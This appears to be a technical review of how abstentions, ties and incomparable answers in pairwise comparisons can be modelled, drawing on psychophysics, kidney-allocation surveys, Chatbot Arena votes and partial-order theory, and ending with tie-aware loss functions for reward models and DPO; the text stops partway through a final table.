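*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) shows how valuable abstentions can be in the best case. It studies classification rather than pairwise comparison. In the simplest version of the problem, every point on a line from 0 to 1 belongs to one of two classes, and the algorithm has to find the boundary between them. For each point the algorithm queries, the labeller names a class, sometimes wrongly, or abstains.

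The algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the boundary, and repeatedly queries the labeller at the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along it. If the labeller abstains significantly less often at the first-quarter point than at the middle, the boundary must be closer to the middle, so the algorithm cuts off the first quarter of the interval. It can also make this cut if the labels at the first-quarter point clearly favour the class on the left. The same tests apply at the other end, and each cut leaves three quarters of the interval.

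Yan and colleagues need only weak conditions for the answer to be correct. The abstention rate must never fall as a point gets closer to the boundary, and at least half of the labels at each point must be right on average.

The large savings need a stricter condition, which is that the chance of getting a label must fall by at least some fixed fraction whenever the distance to the boundary shrinks by a third or more. This chance must therefore reach zero at the boundary, meaning that the labeller always abstains there.

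Suppose that at a small distance Δ from the boundary, a rater gives a label with probability proportional to Δ^α, and the label is right with a probability that exceeds one half by an amount proportional to Δ^β. To locate the boundary to within ε, an algorithm that relies on the labels needs about ε^(−α−2β) questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Using the abstentions reduces this to about ε^(−α). With α = β = 1 and ε = 0.01, these expressions equal 1,000,000 and 100. Yan and colleagues prove that ε^(−α) is nearly the best possible for α up to 2, and their algorithm reaches it without knowing α or β.

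The saving is so large because labels near the boundary are almost coin flips, and it takes many of them to show which class is slightly more common. But the rate at which labels arrive differs by a fixed proportion between points at different distances from the boundary, so a few labels are enough to detect the difference.

Placing a new item on a scale of items with known scores is a similar problem. The boundary is the new item's score, and raters abstain most often on reference items with that score. The logistic margin model meets the weak conditions but not the strict one, since with a margin of 1 raters abstain on only 46% of equal pairs. A larger margin would not help, because the abstention rate always levels off at its peak, so the chance of a vote is nearly the same at any two small distances from the boundary. Yan and colleagues point out that abstentions cannot locate the boundary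 if their rate is flat near it. Under the margin model, halving the error in an item's score therefore takes about four times as many comparisons, with or without abstentions.

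## Do raters abstain because the two options are equal?

The margin model assumes that raters abstain because two items look too close to call. This assumption works well when people compare simple visual features, such as the lengths of two lines, but less well when they choose between patients who need a kidney or between two chatbots' answers.

### Comparing lines and patterns

Psychophysics studies how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. An experimenter can set the exact difference in length between two lines, for example, and show the pair to the same person many times. Most other reasons for abstaining, such as disliking both options or being unfamiliar with one, don't apply.

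In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) assume that an observer subtracts the first sensation from the second, and that both sensations have normal errors. The observer is undecided if the difference lies between two limits, δ₁ and δ₂. If the limits are equally far from zero, this is the margin model with normal errors.

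The model was fitted to data from earlier experiments that had allowed "undecided" answers. In one, three observers judged which of two striped patterns had more contrast. In another, two observers compared a vertical line with a horizontal one. Undecided answers were most common when the two stimuli looked about equal and became rarer as the difference grew, as the margin model predicts. Statistical tests did not reject the model for any of the five observers, but these tests were not very strict, because the model had up to 12 extra parameters for answers observers reported wrongly.

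The undecided zone was not always centred on zero, and the direction of the shift varied between observers. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana use limits of −2 and 1 as an illustration. With these limits, an observer who sees two equally strong stimuli will be undecided 68% of the time, name the second 24% of the time and name the first 8% of the time. If an analyst discards the undecided answers, the second stimulus appears to win three times out of four. Showing each pair equally often in both orders balances out this bias.

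Forced choice makes such biases hard to detect, because observers who guess may favour one position. For example, a line's orientation is known to affect how long it looks. In the line experiment, when two observers could say they were undecided, the model fitted their answers very badly if it assumed that orientation made no difference. When the same observers had to choose, the model fitted about equally well with or without this assumption, because biased guessing could also account for the difference between the lines.

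García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also simulated 2,000 observers and found that three-answer data gave more accurate estimates than the same number of forced choices, though their own model had generated the answers. They note that early psychophysicists widely used the three-answer format. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in the nineteenth century, counted an undecided answer as half right and half wrong, much as analysts today count it as half a vote for each option.

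### Who should receive the kidney?

McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption, and told participants that the patient who didn't receive it would probably die within a year. In the first study, 62 participants could answer "flip a coin" and 60 had to choose a patient. Both groups saw the same 15 pairs, and in every pair both groups chose the same patient more often. They call this patient the majority patient.

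Under forced choice, the majority patients received 751 of 900 votes, or 83%. When participants could flip a coin, the majority patients received 581 votes and the others 74, with 275 coin flips. The majority patients' share is 89% if the coin flips are discarded and 77% if they are split equally. McElfresh and colleagues found that both figures differed significantly from the forced-choice share (p < 0.01), although their tests treat each participant's 15 answers as independent. They conclude that people don't abstain only when two options are equal or nearly so.

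The totals don't support this conclusion. A margin model in which raters follow their leanings when forced to choose predicts the same order, since discarding abstentions exaggerates the majority and splitting them understates it. Fitting the logistic version to the three totals gives a score gap of 1.48 and a margin of 0.97. The fitted model predicts that the majority patients would get 81% of forced votes, close to the actual 83%. The first study therefore rules out two ways of counting abstentions, but its totals are consistent with people flipping a coin because the patients seem close. If the two groups had similar views, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the majority patient under forced choice.

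The results for individual questions are harder to reconcile with the margin model. If all questions have the same margin and the same size of error, two questions with the same forced-choice result should also have the same rate of coin flips. The table compares two such pairs of questions.

| Question | Forced choice (majority / minority) | Coin flip allowed (majority / coin flip / minority) |
|---|---|---|
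| 9 | 43 / 17 | 29 / 25 / 8 |
| 11 | 43 / 17 | 41 / 9 / 12 |
| 10 | 54 / 6 | 22 / 35 / 5 |
| 12 | 54 / 6 | 51 / 8 / 3 |

With a margin of 1, the logistic model predicts about 24 coin flips for questions 9 and 11 and about 12 for questions 10 and 12. These predictions are roughly right for questions 9 and 12 but far off for questions 10 and 11. Across all 15 questions, the correlation between the majority's share of forced votes and the number of coin flips is 0.00, whereas the model predicts a clearly negative correlation.

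Participants may still have flipped coins because they personally saw the patients as nearly equal. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that A has three drinks a week and B has four. Under forced choice, participants overwhelmingly picked A, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Presumably they thought A was the better candidate, but only by a tiny amount. In the margin model, the gap between the patients is then small compared with the margin but large compared with the errors. Question 10 fits this description, and it was the only question on which more than half of the participants flipped a coin.

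On Question 11, by contrast, the votes were divided but few participants flipped a coin, so most of them probably had a clear preference and disagreed about which patient was better. The gap between the two patients would then be small on average but large for most individuals. A fair test of whether raters abstain because the options are equal therefore needs a separate model for each participant.

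Raters may also choose a coin flip for reasons other than indecision. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some participants may have thought it was fair, or wanted to avoid responsibility. Someone could believe that A is a slightly better candidate and also that one drink a week shouldn't decide who lives. She would see the difference, so the margin she needs before choosing would depend on the stakes rather than on her perception.

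### Five reasons to flip a coin

In the second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant. Each participant judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. Of the 132 participants who had the option to flip a coin and passed the attention checks, 26 never flipped it. The analysis covers the other 106.

A patient's score s is a weighted sum of the three features, and each participant has her own weights. Every model gives a strength S to each of the three possible answers, and the chance of an answer is

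P(answer) = e^S / (sum of e^S over all three answers)

The models differ in why a participant would choose to flip a coin. In the table, λ is a threshold that the researchers fitted for each participant, and its meaning depends on the model. The formula for the strength of naming patient j is the same as for patient i, with i and j swapped.

| Reason for flipping a coin | Strength of naming i | Strength of a coin flip | Best model for |
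|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | sᵢ − sⱼ | λ | 29 people |
| Large difference | sᵢ − sⱼ | 2\|sᵢ − sⱼ\| − λ | 11 people |
| Both poor | sᵢ | λ | 8 people |
| Both good | sᵢ | 2 min(sᵢ, sⱼ) − λ | 22 people |
| Conflict between features | i's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0 people |

For example, in the small-difference model with λ = 1, if i scores 1 more than j, the strengths are 1 for naming i, 1 for flipping a coin and −1 for naming j. The participant then names i 47% of the time, flips a coin 47% and names j 6%. If the gap grows to 3, she names i 88% of the time and flips a coin 12%.

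This is Davidson's model in a different notation, with the score gaps doubled and ν equal to e^λ, so the study didn't test the Rao-Kupper version of the margin model. McElfresh and colleagues also allowed only positive values of λ here. This forces the probability of a coin flip between two equal patients to be at least one third, which poorly describes someone who rarely flips coins.

The study fitted each model to 20 of each participant's answers and tested its predictions on the other 20. A neural network predicted best for 30 of the 106 participants, a standard logit model for 5, and random guessing for 1. The study concludes that no single model describes everyone, and that some people flip coins for reasons other than a small difference between the options.

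The counts are weak evidence about any one person's reasons because the models' predictions were so similar. For the median participant, the small-difference model gave the actual test answers a geometric mean probability of about 43%, and the both-good model gave them about 44%. Over 20 answers, a difference of this size favours one model by a factor of only about 1.5, so chance must have decided many of the first places. The neural network came first more often than any other model, yet its geometric mean for the median participant was 32%, slightly worse than guessing among the three answers.

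McElfresh and colleagues also fitted single models to a whole group, which gives each model far more data. With 100 participants in the training data, the small-difference model gave the actual answers a typical probability of 42%, compared with 35% to 39% for the other four. With only 20 participants, the both-good model was slightly ahead, at 42% against 41%. A small difference is therefore the best single explanation in the larger group, but it is incomplete, because a neural network reached 46% there by finding patterns that the simple models missed.

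Small differences between scores may partly explain the both-good model's success. According to the model's description, a participant flips a coin when both scores are above λ, but the formula in the main text, shown in the table, also requires the scores to be close. Suppose λ is 1. With scores of 5 and 2, both above λ, a coin flip has a strength of only 3, compared with 5 for naming the better patient. With scores of 5 and 4, the coin flip has a strength of 7 and becomes the most likely answer. The paper's appendix uses a different formula that matches the description. If the researchers fitted the main-text formula, some of the 22 people in that row may have flipped coins because the patients seemed close.

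The conflict model did worst, but its formula is very strict. It scores the case for a patient by her smallest advantage on any feature, so if the two patients tie on one feature, the score can't be above zero, however large her other advantages are. In about 47% of the randomly generated pairs, both patients had the same number of dependents or the same number of drinks. A model that let people add up advantages when choosing, and used conflict only to explain coin flips, might have done better.

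McElfresh and colleagues also applied the models to a second group of 132 people who had to choose. They assumed that someone who would have flipped a coin either draws again from her preferences until she gets a definite answer or picks a patient at random. Both difference models predicted these choices better than the standard logit model, typically giving the actual choice a probability of about 63%, compared with 58% for logit. The researchers take this as a sign that indecision shapes people's choices even when they can't express it.

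The difference models may fit better simply because they can represent people with stronger and more consistent preferences. If people always draw again, both models become the standard logit model with all the weights doubled. The researchers limited each weight to between −1 and 1, so the standard model could not represent preferences as strong.

### What a draw between chatbots means

Tang and colleagues tested whether draws depend more on the question than on the models being compared. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions in 3,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions (difficulty 0) as on others, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective (subjectivity 0).

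The most subjective questions led to fewer draws, while intermediate levels of subjectivity made no significant difference. Tang and colleagues analysed difficulty and subjectivity separately, but simple factual questions are both easy and objective, so the two results may largely reflect one effect.

These results don't show that users declare draws for reasons other than closeness. Tang and colleagues measured closeness by the two models' overall ratings, but users compare two particular answers. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France correctly, so a draw between them may reflect equally good answers. Such a draw is a problem for a margin model with one score per model, which can explain it only as random error, but it supports the idea that people abstain when the options they see are close.

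*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the answers, using 135,634 votes from the same website, by then called LMArena. For maths questions with a definite answer, two language models judged whether each response was correct. The two judges agreed in 2,143 comparisons, and both responses were correct in 67% of those. Users declared a draw in 44% of the comparisons with two correct responses, compared with 27.5% of all votes.

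Users still picked a winner in the other 56%, possibly because of style. The two responses in these cases differed more in style than responses paired at random. One of two equally correct answers can explain the solution more clearly or briefly, so users may prefer it even though an analyst who checks only correctness would call the pair a tie.

The data contained over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and the responses were often almost identical. Users still picked a winner 79% of the time, so draws were rarer than average. Jung and colleagues suspect that these choices were arbitrary. If so, people don't always abstain when they see no difference, even when they have a button for it. Some users may also have preferred a friendlier greeting. The result fits poorly with Tang and colleagues' claim that very easy questions lead to draws. Jung and colleagues cite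 that claim but did not set out to test it.

### When both answers are bad

Chatbot Arena had two buttons for voters who didn't want to name a winner, "tie" and "both are bad". Tang and colleagues treat all draws as one category. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) counts the two separately in about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of the votes and "both are bad" 17.0%, so nearly half of the votes without a winner were complaints about quality.

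They assume that a voter has a minimum standard r and clicks "both are bad" when the better of the two answers falls below it. Without random error, this is the same rule as the both-poor model in the kidney study. That was the best model for only 8 of 106 participants, so how often people abstain for this reason probably depends on what they are comparing.

Raters' use of the two buttons also changed differently over time. Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. Almost all the increase came from votes that would earlier have named a winner. Fourteen pairs drew many votes in both years. All of them got more "both are bad" votes in the second year, and the average share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

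Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to voters who expected more as better models appeared. Votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder prompts could also have made votes harsher, but the trend was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers allowed for the prompt's language, length and difficulty. They couldn't see the text of the prompts, so they can't rule out changes that these measures miss. They also can't tell whether voters raised their standards or just looked more closely for mistakes.

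From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner, so the models had not become closer in strength. An analyst who counts "both are bad" votes as ties would mistake voters' harsher standards for a wider tie margin, λ. If abstentions between equal models rise from 30% to 44%, the logistic estimate of λ rises from 0.62 to 0.94. The partial ranking could then leave more pairs of models unranked, even though voters choose between them as before.

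An analyst can correct for this drift if some unchanged models stay on the site. For each of 18 such models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs without that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. For new surveys, they suggest asking raters which answer in each pair is better and, as a separate question, whether the answers are acceptable.

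## How can incomparability be modelled when one score is not enough?

A rater may abstain because each option is better on a different criterion, as when one chatbot response is more accurate and another is easier to read. The kidney study's model of such conflicts predicted badly, but its formula was so strict that this is weak evidence against conflict-based explanations in general. The margin model cannot reproduce some of the partial rankings that two criteria produce, whatever scores and margin are chosen.

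### Four responses that no margin can rank

Suppose that four responses have these values for accuracy and clarity:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 4 |
| d | 0 | 3 |

One response dominates another if it is better on both criteria. Here a dominates b, and c dominates d. In each of the other four pairs, one response is more accurate and the other is clearer, so the two are incomparable.

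To rank a above b and c above d, a margin model needs s(a) − s(b) > λ and s(c) − s(d) > λ. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping gives

[s(a) − s(d)] + [s(c) − s(b)] > 2λ

At least one of the bracketed gaps must exceed λ, so the model also ranks a above d or c above b, although both pairs are incomparable.

A fitted model can do even worse. Suppose 100 raters compare each pair. If one response dominates, 90 raters choose it and 10 abstain. Otherwise, 90 abstain and the other 10 split evenly. The best-fitting logistic model has a margin of 2.44 and gives a and c the same score, 2.30 above b and d. It predicts that 53% of raters abstain both between a and b and between a and d, but the actual figures are 10% and 90%. Since 2.30 is below the margin, the fitted ranking leaves all six pairs unranked, including the two on which 90 raters agreed.

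### Semiorders

A partial order that scores and a single margin can produce is called a semiorder. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe people who don't notice small differences. A 1958 theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes implies that a finite partial order is a semiorder exactly when it contains neither of two four-item patterns. One pattern is the example above, with two separate ranked pairs. The other is a chain of three items with a fourth item unranked against all of them. These are the two shapes, out of 16, that the Plackett-Luce model could not produce.

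Giving each item its own margin solves only part of the problem. Suppose that i ranks above j when their score gap exceeds the sum of their two margins. An item with a wide margin, such as a college that few raters know, can then be incomparable to every item in a chain of ranked items. But if a ranks above b and c ranks above d, adding the two inequalities shows that a must still rank above d or c above b.

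Both patterns should be common when items differ on two criteria. If the criteria are unrelated, a random set of four items has a one in eight chance of forming one of these patterns. Twenty items contain 4,845 sets of four, so a single margin would be unable to represent about 600 of them on average.

### More than one score

A model can give each item several scores and rank i above j only if i is higher on all of them. This produces a partial order, and with enough scores it can produce any finite one. The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings that together agree on exactly its ranked pairs. The partial order of the four responses has dimension 2. Sorting them by accuracy gives a, b, c, d, and sorting them by clarity gives c, d, a, b. The two lists agree only that a is above b and c is above d.

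Some partial orders need three scores. One example has six items, x₁, x₂, x₃, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Each x is above the two y's with different numbers and unranked against the y with the same number. For each number, at least one score must rank y above x, because otherwise they would all rank x above y. No single score can do this for two numbers. Ranking y₁ above x₁ and y₂ above x₂, for example, would create a cycle, because the score must also rank x₁ above y₂ and x₂ above y₁. The order therefore needs at least three scores.

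Finding the fewest scores that can represent a partial order is hard for large sets of items. A computer can quickly check whether two scores are enough, but checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is this hard even when every relation is known for certain, and a survey gives only noisy answers about some of the pairs. Enough scores can represent any partial order, so an analyst also risks adding scores that only fit the noise. Researchers usually choose the number of scores in advance.

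### A model with four answers

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, fit several scores to comparisons in which "incomparable" is a possible answer. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn the most reward. Here the algorithm has to infer the rewards from an expert's comparisons of two trajectories, which are records of what the agent did. The expert can answer that the first is better, the second is better, she is indifferent, or the two are incomparable.

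With two criteria, let x and y be the first trajectory's lead on each one, which is negative if it is behind. Each answer has a strength, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that strength:

- First better: (x + y)/2
- Second better: −(x + y)/2
- Indifferent: a constant t
- Incomparable: k|x − y| + u

The constants t and u reflect how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and k controls how strongly conflict between the criteria leads to "incomparable". With a single criterion and no "incomparable" answer, the model is Davidson's model with ν = eᵗ.

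The next table applies the model to the four responses, with t = 1, k = 0.35 and u = 0. It doubles all the accuracy and clarity values to make the expert's answers more decisive. The figures are percentages, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Pair | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 66 | 1 | 24 | 9 |
| a and c | 1 | 1 | 4 | 93 |
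| a and d | 10 | 0 | 4 | 87 |
| Two identical responses | 17 | 17 | 48 | 17 |

Unlike the margin model, this model can predict a clear preference between a and b and frequent "incomparable" answers between a and d. It is also less rigid than strict dominance. If one response leads by 10 on accuracy and trails by 1 on clarity, the model gives that response a 64% chance of being chosen and an "incomparable" answer only a 34% chance.

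Drago and colleagues want the model to meet two conditions. When options are far apart and in conflict, "incomparable" should be the most likely answer. When one option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, raters should be more likely to choose it than to answer "incomparable". With two criteria, any k between 0 and 1/2 meets both conditions if t is positive and u is zero or negative, but with four or more criteria, no value of the conflict constant does. This is because, for more than two criteria, the model measures conflict by the standard deviation of the leads, which is large whenever they differ in size, even if they all favour the same option.

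### Why the fit can get stuck

The analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood, as in the margin model. Drago and colleagues assume that each score is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, such as how often the agent visited each place, and estimate the weights. But the negative log-likelihood is no longer convex, so a search may stop before it reaches the best fit.

They prove that any model of this kind has this problem. Consider pairs in which the first option leads by x on one criterion and trails by x on the other. "Indifferent" should be the most likely answer when x is 0, and "incomparable" when x is very large in either direction. Suppose that the negative logarithm of each answer's probability were convex:

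1. A convex curve can level off in both directions only if it is flat. The probability of "incomparable" would therefore be the same, p, for every x.
2. At the extremes, p is the largest of four probabilities, so it is above 1/4. At x = 0, "indifferent" is more likely still, so p is below 1/2.
3. "Indifferent" is less likely than p at the extremes and more likely than p in the middle. Convexity allows this only if its probability falls to zero at both extremes.
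4. The two preferences would then share 1 − p at the extremes. This is more than p, and each of them is less likely than p, so neither can fall to zero. Their curves also level off in both directions and must be flat.
5. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. But "indifferent" is more likely than p in the middle and has a probability of zero at the extremes, which is a contradiction.

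For two criteria, Drago and colleagues find the best fit by solving a limited number of convex problems, but they have no efficient method for three. They also prove an upper bound on the error when the search stops too early. Part of that bound depends on how common "incomparable" answers are and does not shrink as data accumulate.

### Which criteria the answers can recover

Even the best fit may not reveal the criteria. In this model, the answers depend only on the sum of the leads and on how spread out they are. With two criteria, these two numbers determine the leads, but not which lead belongs to which criterion. The size of the conflict also remains uncertain, because halving k and doubling the differences between the criteria would not change the probability of any answer.

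With three criteria, the model can give all four answers the same probabilities in two different cases. Suppose the first option leads the second by 3, 0 and 0 in one case, and by 2, 2 and −1 in the other. In both cases the leads sum to 3 and their squares sum to 9, so the spread is the same and so are the probabilities. Yet the first option is never worse in the first case, while it loses on one criterion in the second. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Drago and colleagues prove that infinitely many sets of three scores fit the answers equally well. The total of the scores can still be recovered, so an agent that cares equally about all the criteria would not be affected.

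Their only experiment illustrates this difference. An agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with two objectives, reaching the bottom-right cell and reaching the top row. A simulated expert compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step trajectories, and the researchers averaged the results of ten runs. The estimated rewards closely matched the true ones, apart from constant shifts that the comparisons can't reveal. When the researchers added obstacles and a third objective, staying away from them, part of the penalty for going near obstacles appeared in the estimates for the other two objectives.

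The researchers simulated an expert who answered according to the same model they fitted, and they set the conflict constant to its true value. They also assumed that the number of criteria was known, and that experts call options incomparable because of conflict rather than a lack of information. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how real people would use the four answers. The researchers also did not compare their method with discarding the "incomparable" answers, so the practical benefit of using those answers is unknown.

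### Learning a partial order by asking questions

If answers contain no errors, an algorithm can find a partial order without assuming anything about scores. Each question compares two items, and the answer is either which one is higher or that they are incomparable. In *Sorting and Selection in Posets* (partially ordered sets), Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues (2007) study how many of these questions an algorithm needs.

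In the worst case, all n items are incomparable, so no answer can be used to infer another and the algorithm has to query all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. It can use far fewer queries if the width w, the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable items, is small. The four responses have a width of 2.

A partial order of width w can be split into w chains, within which every pair is ranked. The simplest algorithm inserts items one at a time. It searches each chain for the lowest item above the new one and the highest item below it. Since the chain is in order, the algorithm can start in the middle and halve the search with each question, so each search of a 100-item chain takes about seven questions. The total number of questions grows in proportion to wn log n. Daskalakis and colleagues improve this to n(w + log n), which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Their algorithm uses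 fewer questions on insertions that would rule out few of the remaining possible orders. Finding only the items at one end of the order, such as those that nothing beats, takes a number of questions proportional to wn.

Comparing every pair of the 261 colleges would take 33,930 questions. If the width were 10, the improved formula would give about 4,700, ignoring the constant factor. *The asymptotic complexity of partial sorting* (Heitzig, 2018) shows that large partial orders take about n²/4 questions on average, roughly half of all pairs. Real surveys would probably need fewer, because almost all large partial orders have just three levels, and a ranking of colleges is unlikely to look like that.

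These results assume an expert who always recognises incomparability and never makes mistakes. An algorithm using real raters would have to repeat questions, because a single wrong answer during an insertion could misplace an item relative to many others.

### Using decoys

In *Decoy Bandits Dueling on a Poset* (2016), published the following year as *Bandits Dueling on Partially Ordered Sets*, Audiffren and Ralaivola try to detect incomparability from forced choices. They use a "dueling bandit" algorithm, which repeatedly picks two items and observes a noisy winner, to find the Pareto front, the set of items that no other item beats. They assume that two incomparable items each win half the time. If A is slightly better than B and wins 50.1% of the time, it may take a very large number of direct comparisons to show that the pair is comparable, and no fixed number is enough for every such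 pair.

Their solution is to make a slightly worse copy of each item, called a decoy. The small-improvement test does the reverse, making one item slightly better. Let A′ and B′ be the decoys of A and B. The algorithm compares A with B′ and B with A′. If A is even slightly better than B, it should clearly beat B′. If A and B are incomparable, each should also be incomparable with the other's decoy, so neither comparison should favour one item over the other. Two equal items would each beat the other's decoy.

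If a decoy loses to better items with a probability of at least 1/2 + Δ, the test needs at most

4 ln(4/δ) / Δ²

comparisons, where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong conclusion. With Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,750 comparisons for one pair. Audiffren and Ralaivola's simulations used Δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, which gives about 330,000. To save comparisons, their algorithm first uses direct comparisons to remove items that clearly lose, and tests only the rest with decoys. In simulations, it needed far fewer comparisons than a simple method that compared all pairs equally often, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the partial order.

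A test with a less similar decoy needs fewer comparisons but can give the wrong result. In the four-response example, subtracting 0.5 from both of c's values gives (0.5, 3.5), which is still incomparable with a. Subtracting 3.5 gives (−2.5, 0.5), which a dominates, so the test would wrongly classify a and c as comparable. Audiffren and Ralaivola give the example of a film shown at a resolution of 32 × 24 pixels, which would lose to any other film, whatever its genre.

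The assumption of even odds is a more serious weakness. If raters have to choose between a and d, and most care more about accuracy than clarity, a could win 70% of the time. The algorithm would rank a above d, even though d is clearer. Forced choices don't show whether the majority made this trade-off or saw no conflict.

Audiffren and Ralaivola also applied the algorithm to ratings of 159 films, but they couldn't create decoys for existing data. They simulated each comparison by picking a random user who had rated both films, and tossed a coin when the two ratings were equal. The algorithm returned five films that it could not separate by a clear enough majority. Three of them were also among the five with the highest average ratings. The other two were *Fight Club* and a Star Wars film, in place of *The Godfather: Part II* and *The Usual Suspects*. Audiffren and Ralaivola take this as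 a sign that the method finds the best films in different genres. But without decoys, the algorithm couldn't distinguish incomparable films from films that are close on a single scale.

A second algorithm handles cases where each comparison reveals whether the items are comparable. It collects items that are all comparable with each other, finds the best of them with an ordinary ranking method, removes everything comparable with that item and repeats the process. This algorithm needs no decoys and is much more efficient than the first, so an honest "incomparable" answer could avoid many forced choices.

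### Data that would separate ties from incomparability

The simplest way to distinguish ties from incomparable pairs is to give raters separate buttons for "equally good" and "each is better in a different way". A third button for "I don't know enough" would keep uninformed answers from being counted as either. An analyst could check whether raters understand the buttons by including some pairs that are nearly identical and others in which each item is clearly better in a different way.

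Another option is to keep a single "I can't decide" button and add improved items. Suppose raters abstain on 46% of comparisons between A and C and otherwise split evenly, which fits two equal items with a margin of 1. The analyst creates an improved version, A+, and finds from direct comparisons that it scores 2 higher than A. On a single scale, A+ must also score 2 higher than C, so raters should choose A+ 73% of the time and abstain 22% of the time. If they still abstain on nearly half of the comparisons between A+ and C, the single scale is wrong. The improvement shouldn't be too large, because A+ will dominate C if it improves enough on every criterion.

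Existing surveys can also contain useful evidence. If raters often abstain on pairs with large score gaps, closeness alone can't easily explain it, but conflict or ignorance could. Drago and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options were in conflict, and others in which they did so when the options were similarly attractive. A high abstention rate on one pair therefore does not identify the cause.

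Sets of four items are more informative. Suppose raters clearly prefer a to b and c to d, and rarely abstain on either pair. On any single scale, the gap from a to d or the gap from c to b must be at least as large as the smaller of the gaps from a to b and from c to d, so raters should also rarely abstain on at least one of the pairs a, d and c, b. If they often abstain on both, one scale with one margin can't explain their answers. Unfamiliarity with one item can't explain them either, because each item also appears in a pair on which raters rarely abstain. The same raters should judge all four pairs, since combining answers from people with different scales could produce a similar pattern even if each person had a complete ranking.

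## What happens when reward models and language models learn from ties?

Most datasets for training reward models, or for DPO, have no way to record a tie, but several groups have trained models that learn from ties. Their results are encouraging, but the models were small, and the main experiments used a metric or another model to identify the tied pairs.

### What datasets do with undecided raters

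An early study kept some of these answers. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. They dropped a pair if the rater called the clips incomparable. If she called them equally good, they gave each clip half a vote, so the loss was

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2.

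The developers of Llama 2, a 2023 language model, made raters pick a response and then grade how much better it was. The lowest grade was "negligibly better / unsure", so an unsure rater's pick still counted as a preference. In the loss, they subtracted an offset from the reward gap, with larger offsets for higher grades. According to Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, the offsets could make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easier to tell apart.

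Other developers filtered out close pairs. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO. For Qwen2, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses, which avoided close pairs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three annotators judge each pair and the developer discards pairs with less than 70% agreement, so the vote must be unanimous. Some ties still get through. If two responses are equal and the annotators pick at random, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and the pair enters the dataset with an arbitrary winner.

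Research from 2026 also uses comparisons with a winner. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models on a preferred and an unpreferred response to each prompt, though it describes such data as noisy and often labelled by language models. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses ratings of how strong each preference is, but its loss applies only to pairs with a winner.

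Chen et al. and Liu et al. both wrote in 2024 that they lacked a suitable dataset with human-labelled ties. By then, visitors to Chatbot Arena had clicked "tie" more than 300,000 times, but researchers can train on such votes only if they also have the prompts and responses.

### Adding ties to the DPO loss

In DPO, the score gap between a preferred response w and a rejected response l is

d = β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l))

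This formula doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the gap and replace the Bradley-Terry probability with one from a model that allows ties. With the Rao-Kupper model, the losses are

clear pair: −log σ(d − λ)

tied pair: −log σ(d − λ) − log σ(−d − λ) − log(θ² − 1)

where θ = e^λ. Training minimises the first loss on pairs with a winner and the second on tied pairs. Chen and colleagues don't estimate the margin. They set λ to ln 3, or about 1.10, so that two equal responses tie half the time.

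The Davidson model gives the same tie rate when ν = 2. The better response then wins with probability σ(d/2)², and the pair ties with probability 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). A rater would produce the same probabilities by making two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each with half the gap, and declaring a tie when each response won once.

The next table shows the slope of the log-likelihood, which is how strongly one training pair pushes the gap up or down. The first row uses the plain DPO loss for clear pairs and half-votes for ties.

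| Loss | Clear pair at gaps 0 / 2 / 4 | Tied pair at gaps 0 / 2 / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with half-votes | 0.50 / 0.12 / 0.02 | 0 / −0.38 / −0.48 |
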